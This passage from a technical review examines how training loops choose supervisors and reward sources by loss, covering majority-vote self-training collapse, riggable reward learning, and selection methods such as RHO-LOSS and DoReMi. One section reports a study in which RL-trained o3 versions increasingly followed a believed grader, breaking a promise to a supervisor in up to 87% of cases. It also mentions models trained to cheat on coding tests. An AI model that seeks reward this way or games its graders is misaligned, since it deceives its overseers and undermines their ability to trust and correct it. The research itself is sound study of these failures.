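| Llama 8B, model-written, wrong answers | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B, model-written, right answers | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Llama 8B, human-written | 0.25 | 0.17 | – |
| Gemma 2B, model-written, wrong answers | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2B, model-written, right answers | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2B, human-written | 0.22 | 0.14 | – |

On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the students learned as much from model-written solutions with wrong answers as from those with right answers, and more than from human-written solutions. The human-written solutions were also the least familiar to the students, whose initial loss was higher on them than even on completely flawed model-written solutions. Results improved when a model paraphrased the human solutions, which supports the view that their form was part of the problem.

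A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps, which may be why the students learned from it. But in Countdown, training on wrong answers cut accuracy by about half. A student trained only on failed attempts has no example of a successful search for the right combination. How much the filter helps therefore depends on how much of what the student needs to learn is in the final answer.

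These experiments don't directly test for shared errors, because nobody selected the teachers' wrong solutions to match the student's own mistakes. Tiwari and colleagues provide some evidence that such matches are common. They compared teacher and student rankings separately for correct and incorrect answers, and found that the student's most likely wrong answer also tends to rank high for the teacher. Their method exploits this by using the teacher's most likely wrong answer as the rejected answer in a preference pair, so training pushes the student away from a mistake it might well make. If answers weren't checked for correctness, the same ranking could have made that mistake a target for imitation.

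Even with a filter, a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and choosing familiar solutions could favour the kinds of error the student already tends to make. Many tasks outside mathematics and coding have no answer key, so developers can't filter this way. The danger is probably greatest when answers are short. If a student gives a wrong one-word answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.3, their surprisals are 0.51 and 1.20, so choosing the lower surprisal selects the wrong answer. At the end of a 1,000-token solution, the same difference would change the average surprisal by only 0.0007, and the choice would almost certainly depend on the style of the other 999 tokens.

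## What happens when the choice is repeated over many rounds of training?

Each time a selector chooses a supervisor, training changes the policy, and the changed policy's loss determines the next choice. A small initial preference for one supervisor can therefore grow, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

Suppose reward model A always scores short answers higher and reward model B always scores long ones higher. The policy writes a short answer with probability p, which starts at 55%. In each round, the selector compares the policy's loss on short answers, −ln p, with its loss on long answers, −ln(1 − p), and picks the reward model that favours the length with the lower loss. The policy then takes one gradient step towards that length with a learning rate of 1, so its logit moves by the size of the gradient.

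| Round | Short answers at the start of the round | Loss on A | Loss on B | Short answers if 20% of choices are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 55% |
| 2 | 66% | 0.42 | 1.07 | 63% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 69% |
| 4 | 78% | 0.25 | 1.51 | 74% |
| 5 | 82% | 0.20 | 1.69 | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 84% |

Without random choices, A wins every round. The calculation would be the same if B were right on 90% of the prompts and A on only 60%. If the policy had started at 45%, B would have won every round instead.

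The last column follows the average update when the selector picks at random in a fifth of the rounds. If the random share is ε, the selector picks A in a share 1 − ε/2 of the rounds, and the average push on the logit is 1 − ε/2 − p. The policy therefore settles at 90% short answers instead of approaching 100%. Random choices can also change the winner. There is a 19% chance that the selector randomly picks B in at least one of the first two rounds, and a single such pick takes the policy below 50% and makes B the favourite. But these picks are unrelated to quality, so the new winner is no more likely to be the better reward model.

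The selector's choice has locked in, but the policy stays easy to correct. If a developer stepped in at round 10 and used only B, the high loss would produce large updates, and three rounds would bring the share of short answers down to 47%.

Real reward models agree on many pairs, so the drift should be slower. In LASeR, the DPO loss also resets at the start of each iteration, which removes part of the advantage a reward model gains from being chosen often early on. The likelihood term does not reset. LinUCB's collapse to a single reward model looks similar but may have had other causes.

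### When the learner supplies its own reward

In the limiting case there is no separate supervisor, and the policy's own answers or probabilities determine its reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use a majority vote:

1. The policy writes 64 answers to a question whose solution the program doesn't know.
2. The program takes the most common final answer as the label.
3. Every answer that matches the label earns 1, and every other answer earns 0.
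4. The policy trains on 32 of the answers with GRPO.

The program takes a new vote each time it returns to a question, so the labels change with the policy.

Other methods reward confidence. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), scores an answer by its self-certainty, which is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over all possible tokens and the policy's prediction for the next token. With only two possible tokens, a 50–50 prediction would score 0, a 90–10 prediction 0.51 and a 99–1 prediction 1.61, regardless of which token is right.

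A majority vote amplifies whatever the policy already tends to answer. Suppose it answers a yes/no question 15 times, independently.

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 95% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 20% | 0.4% |

If training made the policy right exactly as often as its vote, a second round would take 60% accuracy to above 99% and 40% accuracy to below 1%. With two possible answers, more votes help only if a single vote is right more than half the time. With many possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any other. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the success of the training depends on how reliable the voted labels are.

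Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on hard questions falls. Suppose the policy is right 70% of the time on 80 questions and 20% of the time on 20 hard ones, for an average of 60%. If it learned to match its votes, its average would rise to 76%, but its accuracy on the hard questions would fall from 20% to 0.4%. The feedback on those questions almost entirely confirms the policy's answers, and a developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement.

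### Early gains and later collapse

Zuo and colleagues used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the unlabelled questions of several tests. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, its accuracy came close to that of a model trained on the test's true answers. The trained model's single answers were also more accurate than the original model's majority votes, so it did more than learn to repeat those votes.

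Zuo and colleagues found that on AIME 2024, only 37% of the voted labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct. They call this a "lucky hit": when the label is wrong, wrong answers that don't match it still correctly get zero reward. Suppose that among 64 answers, the most common is wrong and appears four times, while the right answer appears once. The reward is wrong for those five answers and correct for the other 59, or 92%. But GRPO gives each of the four rewarded answers a score of 3.87 and all the others, including the right one, −0.26, so the update reinforces only the wrong answer even though most of the rewards are correct.

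Rewarding wrong answers is also the mistake that remains as training proceeds. In a run with a smaller Qwen model on MATH-500, *TRUER* (2026) found that such rewards made up 82% of reward errors in the final stretch of training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this happens because a popular wrong answer earns the reward, which increases its share of the vote in the next round.

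Longer training on more questions can end in collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with majority-vote rewards on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems it had not seen. On two of the sets, its peak accuracy matched that of training on true answers. On the third, the 17,398 harder DAPO problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, then fell sharply just as its majority-vote reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question.

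The reward explains why. If 70% of a policy's answers to a question agree, its average reward is 0.7. A policy that always answers "1", whatever the question, gets the maximum reward of 1.0.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could locate using true answers for 1% of the DAPO problems.
- They took one majority vote with the original model and kept those labels fixed. Training stayed stable, with accuracy comparable to that of the changing labels.
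- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data, even when they measured easiness by the size of the majority and used no true answers.

Training on the fixed labels stayed stable, even though they contained all the original model's wrong votes, because a mistake couldn't gain votes from one round to the next. The collapse therefore came from updating the labels and not just from their initial errors.

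Confidence rewards follow a similar course. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, using self-certainty and two other measures of confidence as rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, then fell, eventually below its starting level. The majority-vote run peaked at 400 to 600 steps, but the difference is smaller when measured in problems, because each step here covered 128 problems instead of 16. Accuracy peaked after about 2,600 problems with confidence rewards and after 6,400 to 9,600 with majority voting.

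Most of the early gain came from the models following instructions better, and their reasoning improved only a little. As training continued, they used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often appear where a model reconsiders a step. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that all three rewards lower the entropy of a model's predictions, a measure of how varied they are. Models already tuned to follow instructions started with low entropy and gained little. One specialised mathematics model kept improving throughout, so performance doesn't always decline within a training run.

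In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared many rewards of both kinds and concluded that all of them sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps if its confidence matches its correctness. Performance rose and then fell with every method they tested, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices.

They also found that training on small data sets avoids collapse, even when all the initial majorities are wrong. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They attribute this to the policy soon settling on one answer to each problem, after which every answer in a group earns the same reward and the updates stop. With thousands of problems, they argue, the policy keeps meeting new ones, and giving them all the same answer becomes an easier way to be consistent. *Collective Dynamics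 of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) supports this account. It finds a sharp threshold in the number of problems, above which their effects on one another cause collapse. It also reports that models that start out confident never collapse.

However, avoiding collapse does not make the answers right. The updates also stop when the policy always gives the same wrong answer to a problem.

*The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes majority-vote training, where the set of possible answers is fixed, as a race between the leading answers. Its method predicts before training which questions are still undecided. On the other questions, the early leader wins, much as reward model A did.

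### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Training on majority votes can sometimes repair many wrong majorities, even though each vote strengthens its own question's leading answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why. All the questions in a batch change the same parameters, and at practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's answers to it.

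The effect of the errors therefore depends on how they add up. Suppose 100 wrong labels each push the parameters with a force of size 1. The sum of these pushes has a size of about 10 if their directions are unrelated, but 100 if they all point the same way. The useful parts of the gradients point in a common direction, so in a large batch they can outweigh even frequent errors if those errors are unrelated.

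Wilson and colleagues compared updates from majority votes with updates from true answers on five models. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two kinds of update pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In the first batch of one run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

Reversing 30% of the true rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged, though by the paper's formula it shortened the expected update to 40% of its length. When the same share was reversed using the same rule throughout, targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the update lost its original direction. Rewards that favour one kind of answer on every question, including those from a learned reward model, also did measurably worse than majority votes.

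The loop with two reward models is more worrying than a majority vote with the same error rate, because a preference for short answers pushes in much the same direction on every prompt and a larger batch doesn't average it out. The results also describe single updates, measured at points along a run. Over a whole run, the model trained on true answers still finished ahead. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when the policy holds a widespread misconception or returns to the same questions until the errors accumulate.

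### Confidence learned from a biased sample

In self-training, a method much older than language models, a classifier learns from a few labelled examples, labels the unlabelled ones on which it is most confident, adds them to its training set and repeats. Like the single network in the comparison with Co-teaching, which selects its own examples, the classifier has no outside check on an early mistake.

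*Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training* (Odonnat, Feofanov and Redko, 2024) studies self-training when the labelled examples are not a random sample. A bank, for instance, knows who repaid a loan only among the applicants it approved. A classifier trained on those applicants can be very confident about the rejected ones, although nothing in its data shows how they would have behaved. Self-training then adds the classifier's guesses about them to the training data as if they were facts. The researchers found that this selection bias lowered the accuracy of popular self-training methods, because a network's usual confidence score is high even for wrong predictions, and the bias makes this overconfidence worse.

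Their remedy is to train five simple classifiers that must fit the labelled examples but disagree as much as possible on the unlabelled ones. The confidence score is the probability that two classifiers would pick the same class if each chose at random according to its own predicted probabilities, averaged over pairs of classifiers. If two classifiers both give the classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.82. If one of them reverses the two probabilities, it is 0.18. The score is low wherever classifiers can fit the labelled data and still make different predictions, and on several biased data sets it worked better than the usual confidence score.

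Repeated answers from one policy lack this safeguard. All 64 answers come from the same parameters, and nothing in the training encourages the policy to explore other conclusions the evidence allows. A large majority shows that the policy is consistent, but it may be consistent only because its training data never covered the cases that would have changed its answer.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

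In all these loops, the learner's behaviour affects what the training will reward. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, formalise this for an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given the history of the agent's actions and observations.

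- The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function, the average weighted by those probabilities, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is riggable.
- The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

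The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor brings a reward of 1 if medicine is the right career. Whether the process is riggable depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
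|---|---|---|---|
| The same career, equally likely to be either | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with even odds | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals an answer that was already fixed. If they answer independently, they may disagree. The career then depends on which parent the child asks, but the child can't predict which career each parent will name. In the riggable case, the child can choose the career by choosing the parent.

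Armstrong and colleagues show that riggable processes can lead to strange behaviour. If asking the mother costs 1 point whichever career is right, a child who maximises reward still asks her, because that leaves 9 points, compared with 1 for asking the father. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. As long as the agent hadn't asked, the process treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so the agent went straight for the banker's money, expecting 4.9 points, but its true reward was −0.1.

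A selector driven by loss can meet the definition of riggable. In the loop with two reward models, if the policy's style counts as its action and the chosen reward model as the reward function, then the expected reward function depends on the policy, because a policy that writes 55% short answers gets A and one that writes 45% gets B. If 20% of the choices are random, the selector picks A 90% of the time for the first policy and 10% for the second, so the process is still riggable. If every choice is random, the process is uninfluenceable, but quality has no effect on the choice either. LASeR is also riggable if a different policy would have led the bandit to reward models with different preferences, though the size of the effect in practice is an empirical question.

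A policy can rig majority voting by always answering "1", which makes "1" the label. Fixing the labels in advance removes this influence. Armstrong and colleagues similarly compare a reward written in an envelope an hour ago, which the agent can't influence, with one that somebody will write in an hour, which the agent could write itself. A reward or label fixed in advance can still be wrong, as many of Shafayat and colleagues' labels must have been.

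These definitions describe the process, not the learner's aims. Unlike the child in the example, who plans ahead and chooses a parent to get a certain answer, the policy in the two-model loop doesn't plan anything. It drifts towards A because the selector keeps choosing A. This selection effect would occur even in a model with no concept of a grader. Ordinary GRPO training doesn't reward the policy for bringing in an easier grader later, because it compares answers to the same question within one round.

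### Learners that act on beliefs about their grader

A capable model might also change its answers because of what it believes about its grading. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for one form of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe directly, because a reward-seeking model and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

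The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If both copies then tend to write in the style they associate with the grader, the model favors the grader's preferences over the leadership's. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. It mostly identified the right target, although the results were mixed for the model trained to please users.

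Researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could complete its task only by using it.

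| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version therefore mostly followed the grader, even when this meant deceiving the supervisor. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader more than the original models did. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

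This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader, though the trend comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. The method also measures only the relative influence of the authorities it compares.

The study is much weaker evidence about selectors. The models adapted to the grader they believed they had, but they could not affect which grader they got, and the study did not compare training with and without a selector. It therefore doesn't show that choosing supervisors by loss makes a model reward-seeking, or that a reward-seeking model would try to keep a lenient grader in use. A more direct test would give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about which answers keep the lenient grader in use, then check whether their answers differ.

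## Which ways of choosing supervisors favour correction?

If a low loss favours supervisors that confirm the learner, a selector could look for a high loss instead. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) tested selection by high loss on image classifiers. At each step, the program drew a large batch of images and trained only on the 10% with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the final accuracy was 90%, compared with 87% for images drawn at random. With 10% of the labels switched at random, it was 28%, compared with 85% for random drawing.

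The collapse happens because randomly mislabelled images keep a high loss. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the selector keeps the 10% of images with the highest loss, almost all of the images it keeps can be mislabelled. Unpredictable data has the same effect. A language model's loss on a list of random passwords, for example, stays high however long it trains. Even Co-teaching+, which selects images on which two networks disagree, then keeps only those with a low loss.

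*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) argues that neither a low-loss nor a high-loss rule suits a data set with both wrong labels and rare classes. The table compares these two rules with signals that add other information to the loss.

| Signal | What it measures | Trusted data it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest current loss | Agreement with the learner | None | Picks supervisors that share the learner's errors |
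| Highest current loss | Disagreement with the learner | None | Picks random errors and unlearnable data |
| Drop in loss | How far the learner moves towards the supervisor | None | Rewards falsehoods that are easy to learn |
| Reducible loss | Loss beyond that of a reference model | A held-out set, which must be trustworthy if errors are systematic | Repeats the reference model's errors |
| Gain on a clean set | Whether an update lowers the loss on trusted examples | A small set of checked examples | Misses kinds of error that the set doesn't cover |
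| Worst-served source | Which source has the most reducible loss | As for reducible loss | Gives extra time to a false source if the reference model learned from it |

### Drop in loss

In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used a bandit algorithm to choose which task a network would train on next. The algorithm's reward was the drop in the network's loss on a batch after training on it, divided by the time the batch took.

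Measuring the drop on the same batch overstates progress, though. For a small step with learning rate α, the expected drop is

α(|ḡ|² + V),

where ḡ is the average gradient over everything the source might supply and V is the variance of the gradients around that average. Only the first term is real progress. Suppose every batch from one source pushes a parameter by +1, while batches from a source of random labels push it by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first source has |ḡ|² = 1 and V = 0, and the second has |ḡ|² = 0 and V = 1, so the bandit earns the same from both. If the program measures the drop on a second batch from the same source, the variance term disappears and the random source earns nothing on average.

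A second batch does not protect against a consistent falsehood, because it contains the same falsehood. Suppose a pupil correctly writes "j'ai vingt ans", and one tutor insists on "je suis vingt ans" in every exercise. Another tutor teaches the genders of nouns, which the pupil has to learn one at a time. A week with the first tutor might cut her loss on his corrections from 2.3 to 0.1, while a week with the second might cut her loss on that tutor's corrections from 2.3 to 1.2. The selector would prefer the first tutor, because the loss dropped by 2.2 rather than 1.1. Two tutors who contradict each other could even keep the drop high indefinitely, since each lesson undoes the last one and gives the other tutor something to teach.

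Graves and colleagues used no false sources in their experiments. In one, the network read 11 sets of artificial text that imitated the King James Bible with increasing amounts of structure, and most of the signals gradually moved it towards the more structured text. On 20 question-answering tasks, the network learned faster and completed more tasks when guided by the drop on the same batch than when tasks were chosen uniformly at random. The drop on a second batch helped less, although it is unbiased in theory. Most other signals did no better than uniform choice, which Graves and colleagues call a surprisingly strong benchmark.

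They also considered measuring the drop on the task the developer ultimately cares about, but found that this signal tends to be noisy. They conclude that progress is best measured locally, on the material the network is studying. This is reasonable advice when every source is right, but a local measure can't show when a source is wrong.

### Reducible loss

Mindermann and colleagues propose RHO-LOSS, which subtracts a reference model's loss from the learner's. The reference model is trained only on a held-out part of the data. The difference, called the reducible loss, is high when the learner predicts a label badly but the reference model predicts it well. It is low when the learner already predicts the label well or when neither model can predict it.

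The formula comes from asking which example would most raise the probability that the learner gives to the held-out labels. If D is the data the learner has seen, H the held-out labels and e the label of the new example, Bayes' rule gives

log p(H | D, e) − log p(H | D) = log p(e | D, H) − log p(e | D).

The left side is how much the example would teach the learner about the held-out data. The right side is the learner's current loss on the example minus the loss it would have after also training on the held-out data. Computing this exactly would require retraining the learner repeatedly, so RHO-LOSS replaces the second loss with that of the separate reference model, which a developer can train once and reuse.

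On the CIFAR-10 data with 10% wrong labels, RHO-LOSS reached 91% accuracy, while high-loss selection ended at 28%. On Clothing1M, which has real labelling errors, RHO-LOSS took two passes through the data to match the best accuracy that random drawing achieved in 50. It finished at 72%, compared with 70% for random drawing and 65% for high-loss selection. Choosing examples this way adds considerable computation. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023), which applies the idea to language models, counts a run of the learner over every candidate in the large batch as well as over the examples it trains on. On Clothing1M, RHO-LOSS still used 2.7 times less computation overall than random drawing to reach the same accuracy.

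#### A case where the two losses disagree

The learner in the earlier example answers 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and gives each of its answers a probability of 0.9. Supervisor A is right 90 times, with errors independent of the learner's. Supervisor B is right 75 times, and the learner shares all its errors. The example now also includes supervisor C, which answers at random, and a reference model trained on trusted data. The reference model is right 95 times and also gives each of its answers a probability of 0.9, and its errors are independent of the supervisors'.

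| Supervisor | Learner's loss | Reference model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accurate and independent | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| B, shares the learner's errors | 0.22 | 0.71 | −0.49 |
| C, random | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.00 |

Choosing by lowest current loss gives B, by highest current loss gives C, and by highest reducible loss gives A. Because the learner and the reference model are equally confident, the reducible loss here is ln 9 times the difference between a supervisor's rates of agreement with the reference model and with the learner. A agrees with the reference model on 86% of the questions and with the learner on 66%, while B agrees far more with the learner.

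The choice depends on the reference model being more accurate than the learner. If it answered only 65 questions correctly, with the same confidence, A's reducible loss would be −0.09 and the selector would pick C. Mindermann and colleagues got good results on Clothing1M with a reference model that was only 62% accurate, but they were choosing single images, and a random wrong label has a high loss even under a weak model. Comparing whole supervisors seems to require a better reference model.

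#### When the held-out data has the same errors

RHO-LOSS takes its held-out set from the same source as the training data and doesn't clean it. This works for random errors, which no model can learn to predict, but not for systematic ones. If annotators label 70% of blurred wolves "dog", the reference model learns to give "dog" a probability of 0.7, and its loss on that label is 0.36. A learner that correctly gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 2.30 on "dog". The reducible loss is therefore 1.95 on the wrong label and −1.10 on the right one, so the selector ranks the wrongly labelled images near the top.

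The result reverses when the held-out set has been checked. Suppose the learner has picked up the annotators' habit and the reference model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9. The reducible loss is then 1.10 on "wolf" and −1.95 on "dog". Mindermann and colleagues suggest training the reference model on unbiased data to specify what the learner should do well on when its own training set is biased. They also warn that the method may neglect minority groups. In one of their tests, it chose somewhat fewer images from rare classes than random sampling did, because the reference model had also seen few of them.

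### Gain on a small clean set

Ren and colleagues use trusted examples more directly. For each batch, their program does the following:

1. It works out the gradient of each training example and the average gradient of a small set of examples with checked labels.
2. It multiplies the two together as a dot product, which is positive if a step on the training example would also lower the loss on the checked ones.
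3. It sets negative results to zero, scales the rest to add up to 1, and uses them as the examples' weights in the real update.

Suppose the checked examples have the gradient (1, 1). A useful correction with the gradient (1, 0.5) scores 1.5; an example the learner already fits, with the gradient (0.05, 0.05), scores 0.1; and a wrong label with the gradient (−1, 0.5) scores −0.5. Their weights are 0.94, 0.06 and 0. The rule therefore distinguishes a correction from an error even if the learner has the same loss on both, and it gives little weight to feedback that confirms what the learner already predicts.

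The table gives test accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong. Under uniform noise, a wrong label could be any other class, and the program had 1,000 checked images. Under one-class noise, every wrong label was the same class, as happens when annotators overlook an object and mark the picture as background. In that case, the program had 10 checked images per class.

| Method | Uniform noise, CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise, CIFAR-100 | One-class noise, CIFAR-10 | One-class noise, CIFAR-100 |
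|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 37.8% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 58.0% | 69.5% | 36.6% |
| Ordinary training, then more on the checked images | 78.7% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 54.2% |
| Weights from the checked images | 86.9% | 61.3% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

Under uniform noise on CIFAR-10, random weights did almost as well as weights that used the checked images. Ren and colleagues think that random weights act as a strong regulariser, which stops a network from memorising. A good score under uniform noise is therefore poor evidence that a selector can recognise errors. One-class noise is a better test, and random weights fell 17 and 23 points behind under it.

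Much of the remaining advantage came from having checked images. Under one-class noise, the best method that trained on them just at the end reached 86.0% on CIFAR-10 and 55.8% on CIFAR-100, within 1 and 4 points of the reweighting, respectively. However, the reweighting needs very few checked images. On CIFAR-10, cutting the set to 15 lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Training with reweighting takes roughly three times as long as usual.

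*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025), a theoretical study of such methods, describes a variant that uses clean data to learn a function from an example's loss to its weight. Depending on the clean data, a high loss can raise or lower an example's weight. But unlike the dot product, this function gives a correction and an error the same weight if they have the same loss.

The same calculation could rank whole supervisors. The developer would take a trial training step on each supervisor's labels and keep the supervisor whose step most lowers the loss on the checked examples. This method would miss any kind of mistake that the checked examples don't cover. Once those examples influence training, they are also no longer held out, so the developer needs a second set for testing.

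### The worst-served source

A selector can also give more time to whichever source the learner currently serves worst. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used this method to set the proportions of web text, code, law and other sources in a language model's training data. They trained a small reference model on the usual mixture, then trained a second small model while adjusting the mixture at each step. They multiplied each source's share by e raised to its excess loss over the reference model, then rescaled the shares to add up to 1. If two sources start at 50% and have excess losses of 0.6 and 0.1, their shares become 62% and 38% after one step. They used the average shares over the run as the mixture for a model with 8 billion parameters.

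On the Pile, a collection of 22 kinds of text, the share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. The large model still predicted all 22 kinds better than one trained on the usual mixture. Its average accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it reached the other model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Xie and colleagues also tested each half of the signal alone, favouring either the sources on which the small model had the highest loss or those on which the reference model had the lowest. Neither half gave the full gain, which is consistent with what Mindermann and colleagues found for single images.

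A rule like this works against the lock-in of the loop with two reward models, because a neglected source builds up excess loss until the selector returns to it. That is desirable if every source deserves to be learned. But two reward models can contradict each other, unlike legal opinions and computer code, and the selector may then choose the wrong one because it has the most excess loss. DoReMi's reference model would not prevent this, since it trains on the same sources and learns their falsehoods too.

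### Judging supervisors by an outside result

All the signals so far use the learner's loss on some set of labels. A selector can instead let a supervisor train the learner for a while and then measure how well the learner does at the real task.

Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal (2020), in *DORB*, trained models to write a question that fits a given answer, or a description that fits a set of facts. The bandit algorithm Exp3 chose which of three automatic scores to use as the reward for each stretch of training. The program then tested the model on validation data and gave Exp3 the average of all three scores as its own reward. People rated 200 of the generated questions, and the average relevance rating was 4.56 out of 5 with Exp3, 4.40 when the program alternated between the rewards, and 4.28 when it always used ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human-written text. Coherence ratings barely differed.

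The validation scores were the same three measures that the model trained on, so the bandit could not have detected a weakness common to all three. Only the human ratings were a held-out check, and they favoured the method over simple alternation by just 0.16 points. A second version used a separate bandit to raise each score. The ROUGE-L bandit did not mainly choose ROUGE-L as the reward, because training on the other two measures also raised the ROUGE-L score. A selector that uses results can find this kind of indirect benefit.

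*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to simulated robots. A robot hand that earns a reward only for finishing its task may never succeed by chance, so engineers add shaping rewards for intermediate steps, but these can mislead it. ORSO has GPT-4 write several candidate shaping rewards and starts a separate policy for each. In each round, a selector chooses which policy to train further, and the program scores that policy by the task reward, not the shaping reward it trained on.

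Across six tasks, ORSO's policies matched or beat those trained with expert-designed rewards. With the largest budget, they earned 56% more task reward than those from a method that trained every candidate to the end. Both methods judged results by the task reward, so the comparison shows the value of dividing computing time well but doesn't show how a selector based on loss would have done. How the selector explored also mattered. In a test with 48 and 96 candidates, greedier selectors often committed to a reward that looked good early, and only D3RB consistently found an effective one.

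Giving each candidate its own policy removes much of the feedback described in the previous section. A bad choice in ORSO wastes time but doesn't change the other policies, whereas in LASeR every reward model trains the same policy. However, training a separate copy of a large language model for each candidate would take a lot of compute. ORSO also requires a task reward that somebody can write down, which Zhang and colleagues name as a key limitation.

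Schemes for language models have mostly moved the outside judgment earlier, as with BayesianRouter's human-trained router and the choice of a medical grader in *Eat Your Precision*. The rank–surprisal ratio and majority-vote gating also avoid simply picking the most familiar teacher, but neither uses an outside result.

#### When to pay for an accurate teacher

Trusted judgments cost money, so a selector may also have to decide when they are worth buying. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, formalise this as the Hidden Utility Bandit. At each step, an agent either takes an action, whose value it doesn't get to see, or pays a teacher to say which of two outcomes is better. A teacher with rationality β prefers the better outcome with probability

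1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the difference in value. At β = 0 the answers are random, and as β grows they become always right.

A less accurate teacher can be more informative. Suppose the agent needs to know whether one outcome is better than another by 2 points or by 8. A teacher with β = 50 chooses the better outcome almost every time in both cases. A teacher with β = 0.25 chooses it 62% of the time if the gap is 2 and 88% of the time if it is 8, so the agent can infer the size of the gap from a series of answers.

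The proposed method, active teacher selection, keeps a probability for each possible set of values and simulates future steps to decide whether to act or ask, and whom to ask. On 20 small simulated problems of recommending papers to a student, it earned more reward than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did better when it chose the teacher than when it got one at random. In a simulated vaccine trial, the "teachers" were a symptom survey ($1.20), an antigen test ($42) and a laboratory test ($62). The method found the best vaccine with few tests. A rule that vaccinated everyone and never tested earned slightly more reward during the trial, but it didn't find out which vaccine was best.

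This calculation doesn't favour a teacher for agreeing with the agent. But all the teachers in the model want the same thing and differ only in random error, so the model doesn't cover a teacher with a consistent bias. Estimating β also requires somebody to already know which outcome is better in at least one pair. Freedman and colleagues note that the method would need approximations in place of their exact calculations to work with neural reward models.

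### Taking the choice away from the audited party

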